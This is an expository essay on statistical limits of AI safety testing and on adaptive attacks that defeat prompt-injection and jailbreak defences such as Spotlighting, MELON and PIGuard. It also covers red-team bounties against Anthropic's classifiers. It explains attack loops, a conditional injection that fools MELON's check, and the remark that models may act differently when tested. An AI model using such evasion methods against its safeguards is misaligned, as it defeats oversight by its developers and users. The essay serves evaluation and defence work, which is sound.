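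Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement that civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They thought it unreasonable that the rule exempted software faults. The strict limit makes sense because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

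Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected wait until the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing to 1,054 after 74,364. About twelve times as much testing made the expected wait less than four times as long, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so running without failures before the repair doesn't fully count as evidence that the repaired program is reliable. The same presumably applies when a developer retrains a model that failed a test.

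The two returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and other doubts mattered more, such as whether testers could trust the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. The two also complained that people credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

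In a chatbot benchmark, the oracle is the judge model that marks the answers. If the judge detects only half of all harmful answers, 520 clean verdicts put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the true rate of harmful answers, instead of 0.57%. If it always misses one kind of harmful answer, adding prompts will not help detect that kind.

### One failure against none

A critic of benchmarks might expect one observed failure to count for more than any clean result. Kaur finds that this is true only below a certain failure rate. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in $n$ prompts is

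$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With $r$ at 0.5, the first factor is 2, because the worse model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. The second factor accounts for the $n-1$ refusals, which favour the better model. With 520 prompts and $p_u$ at 0.1%, the ratio is 1.54. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A single failure provides 0.63 bits of evidence, and a clean result provides 0.38 bits.

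As $p_u$ rises, a clean result becomes more surprising and so more informative. The two carry equal evidence at

$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts, or one in 750. Above this rate the clean result is the stronger evidence.

Once $p_u$ passes about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure also counts in the model's favour. If the worse model fails 1% of the time, it should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and the better one two or three. Seeing only one failure is therefore good news, and seeing none is slightly better. Kaur points out this change of direction, but someone who reads only her abstract could easily think that a perfect score cancels out a known failure.

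All of this concerns how often a model fails. The company may instead want to know whether the chatbot can produce a working recipe for a nerve agent at all. In that case, one reproduced example is nearly conclusive, provided the judge was right. If the behaviour is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the chatbot can't do it.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model has learned to refuse anything that begins "Write a tutorial on how to", its refusals of 25 such prompts are largely the same refusal. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

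$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by this figure gives a rough effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. If the correlation were perfect, each template would count once. Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model for published figures, but says that any positive correlation makes a misleading pass more likely.

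She gives a real example of confusion about whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response from the card, even though responses are what users receive.

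Test sets are often small and repetitive. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often run only 40 or 50 of them, sometimes without explaining how they chose. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Technical settings add more noise. When Beyer and colleagues changed only details such as the chat template and numerical precision, one attack's success rate against the same model varied between 71% and 85%.

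They also present the case for small sets, which are cheap and let university researchers try ideas quickly. If an attack works on nearly all of 50 prompts, researchers don't need 5,000 to see that it works. This argument is good for tests of attacks but poor for tests of defences, because a model that refuses all 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of almost 6%.

Red teaming requires a different way of counting trials. Suppose an expert spends a week sending a model 100 prompts, each based on its reply to the last, and fails to break it. Entering 100 in the rule of three and claiming a limit of 3% would be wrong, because the prompts depend on one another. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start afresh without seeing the first expert's notes.

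One campaign can still be worth thousands of benchmark prompts. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. After a failed campaign, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is one-ninth as likely to fail against an unsafe model as against an acceptable one. To get equally strong evidence from a benchmark with $p_u$ at 0.1%, a tester would need about 4,400 clean prompts. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio rises to two-thirds, and its failure is weak evidence of which kind of model it faced. Kaur made up these numbers as an illustration, and nobody yet has good estimates for real teams. Still, the example shows that a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a team's failures informative.

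To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know to be unsafe. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the siren works, but checking whether the alarm detects smoke requires some smoke. Similarly, a red team that reports finding nothing should show that its tests can catch a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a good control may mislead if the real target can recognise a test and behave differently.

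### When two attack success rates are comparable

Many tests do find failures, and people then compare the failure rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often have no sound basis. One requirement is that both rates estimate the same quantity. Jailbreak researchers have made comparisons that fail this requirement, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

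For instance, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for the automated attack GCG. But they generated 392 answers to each request with their method and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while they generated only one with GCG. By the repeated-attempts formula, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

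Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, unaltered, to an old Llama 2 model with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreak methods on the same model; the best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but several of the elaborate methods may have been no better than repeating the request.

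Repetition also makes a false alarm more likely because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, every extra answer is another chance for one. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a batch of 50 harmless answers 64% of the time.

Even when two percentages estimate the same quantity, the measurements may be poor. Chu and colleagues used a set of "harmful" requests, some of which were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

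Judges can also be biased between models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and flags 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, and the models are equally unsafe, but the second appears much safer. This happens in practice. When Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, the gap between the judges' verdicts varied widely with the attack and the model.

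### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can learn more from a prompt than whether the model refused it. A chatbot that refuses a prompt once might still comply with it one time in 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Even when a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test, some may have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones give testers an idea of what a larger set would contain.

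In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely the target model was to produce a particular harmful sentence in reply to each prompt. To make a forecast, they took a small sample of the prompts, converted each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and kept the ten highest scores. They then fitted a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

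Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works 0.01% of the time, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The line then predicts that the most dangerous in 10,000 will work 0.6% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2% of the time. A developer could make this prediction even when every sampled answer in the test was a refusal, if it has access to the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

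The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 was to work, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over all combinations of sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key words. Their predictions of when the most dangerous prompt would work more often than not were correct 75% of the time.

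With an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but probably not to certify a model. The method can address rarer failures than Kaur's formula allows because it uses more than a pass or fail from each prompt. But the developer has to assume that the line continues beyond the data, which Jones and colleagues checked only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model and that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

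### Inputs that the test leaves out

The rule of three needs that last assumption too. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test prompts and $P$ the distribution of prompts the chatbot receives in use, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the chatbot fails on prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. A clean test limits $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$, the failure rate on prompts like those in the test. As Kaur shows, it places no limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$, the failure rate in use. The failures may all lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that contains almost all the prompts users send.

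The chatbot that complies with every request in Welsh is an example of this. Beyer and colleagues note that the common test sets are in English. A million refusals in English would put an upper limit of 0.0003% on the failure rate for English requests, but no limit on the rate for Welsh ones.

To get from the test to real use, the company needs an assumption that connects them. One possibility is that no prompt is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test. Then

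$$\mathbb{E}_P[h]\le c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h],$$

and with $c$ at 10, a clean run of 520 prompts limits the failure rate in use to 5.7%. For ordinary customers, the company could check whether this is plausible by sampling its own traffic. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it every time. If the test had a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing that prompt, $c$ is at least a billion and the limit is meaningless.

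Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software. They argued that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to transfer a prediction from one environment to another. Unlike adversaries, the users they had in mind had no reason to look for inputs the testers had missed.

Kaur tried to measure how far the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are from real ones by comparing them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the benchmark prompts were meant to resemble attacks, and most of the real queries came from people with no hostile purpose. A fairer comparison would use a large collection of real attacks, though even that could contain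 only past ones. Kaur knows of no such public collection, and she thinks that building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

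## What happens when defences that passed their tests meet attackers who adapt?

In most published cases, the defences fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team tuned its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The title refers to the usual order of events, in which a company releases a defence and attackers then study it.

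A static evaluation uses attacks written before the attacker has seen the defence. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker tries something, sees how the defence responds and changes the attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker refines a malicious web page for up to ten rounds, and others in which the attacker reuses a page refined against a different agent. The reused page is a static test of the new agent, however ingenious the page, because nobody changed it in response to that agent's defences.

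### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model distinguish trusted text from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model keeps following it. RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate programs that flag suspicious text.

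Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, and on the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it probably came from what the agent read rather than from the user.

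Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as a loop with four steps. Suppose an attacker wants to make a calendar-reading agent email a stranger. The attacker proposes several texts to plant in a calendar entry, scores how close each comes to working, selects the most promising ones, and uses the results to update how the next batch is written. Without the score, the attacker would learn only whether each attempt succeeded, and the search would be little better than guessing.

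The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would make the harmful output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used them only against RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model made five attempts per session and saw the reply and score each time. Training then adjusted the attacker model to favour whatever had worked.
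- In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new variants of earlier attempts, while another model commented on each variant and marked it from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries to the defended system.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They typed in a text, watched what the agent did, and revised it.

None of these methods was new. The team argued that existing ideas are enough if an attacker makes the effort to adapt them to the defence.

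### Before and after

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces in which the US AI Safety Institute had also tested agents. The fixed attack is a standard one included with AgentDojo. The query counts cover only cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence added | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
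|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching left the agent as useful as before but did little to stop the attacker.

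In the paper's main text, attack success against Spotlighting rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% was measured on a Llama model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success by only two percentage points. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%.

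On another Llama model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. The search soon produced a conditional version of the planted instruction, which the agent obeyed on the real run while doing nothing suspicious on the run meant to catch it.

The remaining four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case the team tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker tried to switch the model from one task to another, such as from judging the mood of a text to detecting spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

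These before-and-after figures overstate the effect of adaptation alone. The fixed attack is a single text, whereas the search succeeds if any of up to 800 queries works, and repeated attempts raise the success rate even when the attacker learns nothing. Nasr and colleagues did not run 800 unadapted attempts for comparison. Still, two results suggest that adaptation mattered. The attack on MELON worked better when the attacker knew the defence's design. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's first proposals all failed, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and then improved them quickly.

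The underlying model also made a large difference. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, the lowest for any combination in the study. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

People collectively did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favoured people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

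The paper also states that contestants defeated every challenge in the wider contest. But its detailed results list a success rate of 0.0% against MELON on one version of Gemini, and against Protect AI's filter on two versions of GPT-5. The claim probably means that contestants defeated each challenge on at least one model.

### Why the original tests missed this

Many of the designers had fitted their defences to attacks that were already public. A model trained on a few attack templates, or a filter tuned on them, learns what those attacks look like. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such defences should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, rather than whether a piece of text resembles an injection. An attacker controls the text and can keep rewording it. A filter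 that has learned to spot commands, for instance, may miss the same request phrased as a report of what a meeting decided.

A better score on a fixed test may mean little. If a designer adds the test's attacks to the training examples, the score will improve, but an attacker who rewords the request may succeed as often as before.

Some designers went beyond fixed lists and ran an attack algorithm, but usually a generic one with little compute. They usually chose GCG, an automated search for strings that stop a model from refusing. Standard GCG needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string only 20 tokens long. Data Sentinel's designers had tested the defence against GCG and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

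Resistance to GCG is weak evidence that a defence is secure, because GCG is often a poor attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to agents and compared it with TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. When the team replaced GCG's calculated word changes with random ones in two of the test workplaces, the random version did at least as well.

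Nasr and colleagues also warn that the models researchers use to grade answers can be fooled. Their own attacker fooled the grader in the StruQ experiments, where it could choose the word it was trying to make the model say. It found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score without revealing anything about StruQ. The team therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

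In this case the error made the attack look stronger than it was. Hofer and colleagues found the same bias when they compared a judge model's verdicts with AgentDojo's own checks, which inspect whether the email was actually sent or the money moved. The judge flagged every real success against Qwen3-4B, but nearly half of the successes it flagged were false. Against GPT-5, about 70% of the flagged successes were false. An adaptive attack's success rate may therefore be exaggerated if it was measured only by a judge model, and a sceptic should ask how the attackers confirmed their successes.

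### The same mistake with images

This had already happened in image recognition. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a model misread it. In one well-known example, a model labelled a picture of a cat as guacamole. Many groups proposed defences, and other researchers kept breaking them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting doctored images. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. Those seven had interfered with the calculation that standard attacks use to find a damaging change. The standard attacks failed, but the damaging changes still existed and other methods found them.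 In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. By then designers knew they were supposed to test their defences against adaptive attacks, and the designers of those thirteen had tried to, but they hadn't used the right ones.

Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* described a defence, published at a top security conference, that classified 92% of images correctly. When he ran its designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that improves a model's accuracy is presumably pushing in the wrong direction, so he reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

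The lesson did not carry over to language models, probably because it had depended on a tool that works well for images. A simple calculation that takes little computing power finds the changes to an image that most increase a model's error, so an expert can test almost any defence automatically. Carlini said he could evaluate an image defence in two days but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, and nobody has a formula for whether an answer explains how to build a bomb.

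Researchers at first copied the automated approach anyway. When these attacks proved slow and unreliable, many used published lists of jailbreaks instead. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences had come to be tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. They think the testing should look more like ordinary computer security, in which skilled people write attacks for one particular target.

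### Were the attackers too powerful?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, and they treat the amount of computing needed to break it as a separate question. This is their answer to designers who might object that almost anything will break if the attacker has unlimited computing power. They accept that some security depends on how much computing an attack needs, since breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. But they see no comparable protection in a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day.

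The paper's own figures weaken the complaint further. The search usually needed 13 to 46 queries against Gemini, few enough for a patient person to type in an afternoon. The complaint is stronger for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, where reinforcement learning used 32 sessions per example and also trained the attacker model.

The attackers also had unusual access. When they attacked filters, they could see the filter's confidence that a text was malicious, and the reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities the target model assigned to its words. By contrast, someone who plants a message on a web page may never learn whether an agent has read it.

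To justify its approach, the team cites Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. The team adds that the contestants succeeded with much less information. Contestants could watch the agent's actions but didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, and they still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

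*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the larger hijacking competition that CAISI helped to analyse. It makes a similar concession, describing its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover both first. One of the 13 models that contestants hijacked was a 70-billion-parameter model from the SecAlign family, which includes MetaSecAlign.

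A defence that experts can beat may still stop less skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call limited but useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The table above partly supports this view. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped every attempt at the fixed attack, so they would probably stop someone who copies an old attack from the internet. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped almost none of the attempts, so they offered little protection on that model even against amateurs.

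Amateurs can also reuse experts' attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. A filter that keeps out casual attackers may therefore fail once a skilled attacker publishes a method, unless its designer keeps updating it.

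### What has happened since

Other teams have reached similar conclusions, though usually with smaller effects. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan et al. bypassed eight defences against prompt injection earlier in 2025, each more than half the time. He et al. retested seven of the twelve defences on small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. This gap may be too large, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 chosen because they were vulnerable.

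The figures may be lower partly because small models are less capable. A model that can't reliably carry out a chain of actions will sometimes fail to carry out the ones an attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues suspected this was why another small model, Gemma3-4B, resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Stronger models have become much harder to hijack with the attacks of 2025. Hofer and colleagues' best automated attack succeeded against GPT-5 less than 5% of the time, although with four separate runs it worked at least once on 30% of the tasks. A few months later, Google DeepMind researchers found that the only openly available adaptive attack they could reproduce beat an older Gemini model in 2 of 80 scenarios. Attacks collected from human contests now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that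 figure comes from replaying old attacks, so it is a static result.

The same researchers then built a stronger attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The swarm could make 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. Its goal was to make the target model take one specific action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring.

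The most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon, which Gray Swan's attackers had hijacked only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. When the swarm's agents also ran on Argon, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 queries, but in only 66% over the full budget. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios.

The result depended heavily on the attacker. When the swarm ran on the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash, Argon resisted for 150 queries in every scenario. A company that had tested Argon only with those attackers would have reported a perfect score from an adaptive test. Experience also helped the attacker. When an Argon swarm with no starting advice attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target resisted for 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the swarm could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios, the target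 resisted in only 5%.

These rates do not measure how often Gemini would do something harmful in ordinary use. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions, so their tests did not measure whether the model would refuse an obviously malicious request. They also switched off the protections Google places around the model. In a small test on AgentDojo with those protections on, a version of the swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

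A few defences have held up under adaptive testing so far, but the tests were limited. He et al. trained models to check each action against the user's task, and six adaptive attacks succeeded about 3% or 4% of the time on average, depending on the model. This test was much better than the ones most of the twelve defences had when they were published, but the defence's designers ran it themselves.

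*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studied attacks that try to make a model disclose protected information. Filtering the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed. The strongest of those lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so it would have passed a 200-round test.

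Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent sets its plan before it reads any outside material, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a related system, Progent, which checks each action against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. But they tried only one such attack, written by hand, on a small and fairly weak model.

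## How do experts test the safeguards of deployed models?

Developers of the most capable models invite skilled people to try to break the safeguards, and record how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, does this testing for several companies. These tests resemble the adaptive attacks on research defences, but the target is a real product.

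### From threat model to retest

Experts start by choosing an attacker to test against and a task for the attacker to complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The assumed attacker has no scientific training and would need detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up in a long process. Those answers would have to be correct, because the attacker couldn't spot a mistake. One forbidden answer is therefore of limited use, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. They chose ten questions as the task.

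The developer then decides what the testers may see and use. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the safeguards worked, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. They also graded each tester's first submission and usually allowed one more try, which is more help than a real attacker would get. The developer also decides whether to close the accounts of testers who keep setting off the filters. If the accounts stay open, the test measures the filters without the account monitoring that would support them in practice.

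Testers search for attacks mostly by hand, through trial and error. Those in this programme tried role-play, codes and long conversations that gradually became more harmful, and some used other models to help write their attacks.

When a jailbroken model answers, testers have to check whether the answer would help an attacker, because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with four options each. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

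Sharma and colleagues compared their testers' answers with those of a model without safeguards. They had one model list the main points in the unguarded answers and another model count how many of those points appeared in a tester's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical unguarded one. Some testers learned to exploit the marking by getting very long replies, which scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied, so the marking probably made the safeguards look weaker than they were.

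The testers' effort is also hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues counted the periods when each tester was using the system, then adjusted the totals using hours some testers reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

Finally, the developer fixes the weaknesses and the testers try again, but the retest can be incomplete. In 2026 AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Decoder, they needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

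### Why testers count hours

Since nearly every system breaks eventually, a pass-or-fail result is of little use, and a percentage score covers only the attacks in the test. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the scores don't measure how long an attacker would need to find a new jailbreak that works every time.

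The time to a first successful attack is closer to what the developer needs to know. Almost anyone can spend ten minutes looking for an attack, but a search that takes an expert hundreds of hours will deter most people and give the developer that much time to notice a suspicious account.

However, the figure depends on who is searching, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts. It also depends on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, one success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average wait of from about 2 to 280 hours.

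The figure also excludes people who copy a published jailbreak, which may take only minutes. The total harm therefore depends on both how long the first search took and how quickly the developer finds out about the jailbreak.

### Two contests over the same idea

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters designed to block weapons-related conversations. One filter checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trains both on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, such as recipes for mustard (permitted) and recipes for mustard gas (forbidden).

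Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week, according to its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
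| Length | Two months | One week, 3–10 February 2025 |
| Active participants | About 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1, and another on the borderline |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the bounty, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. At full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. In the public challenge, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

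Luck could easily explain why the contests seem to have opposite results. If people find an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they will find none in a 4,720-hour test about 28% of the time.

Other features of the public challenge probably made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters.

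The version in the bounty was also unusually strict. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product. Strictness makes a jailbreak test easier to pass, since a filter that refused everything would pass any such test. A later version that targeted chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The public challenge was also about chemical weapons, so it probably used filters closer to the later version.

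Anthropic had also tested the later version on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a program. The filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If the public faced a similar system, a 4.4% success rate on those prompts did not rule out somebody finding a universal jailbreak within a week.

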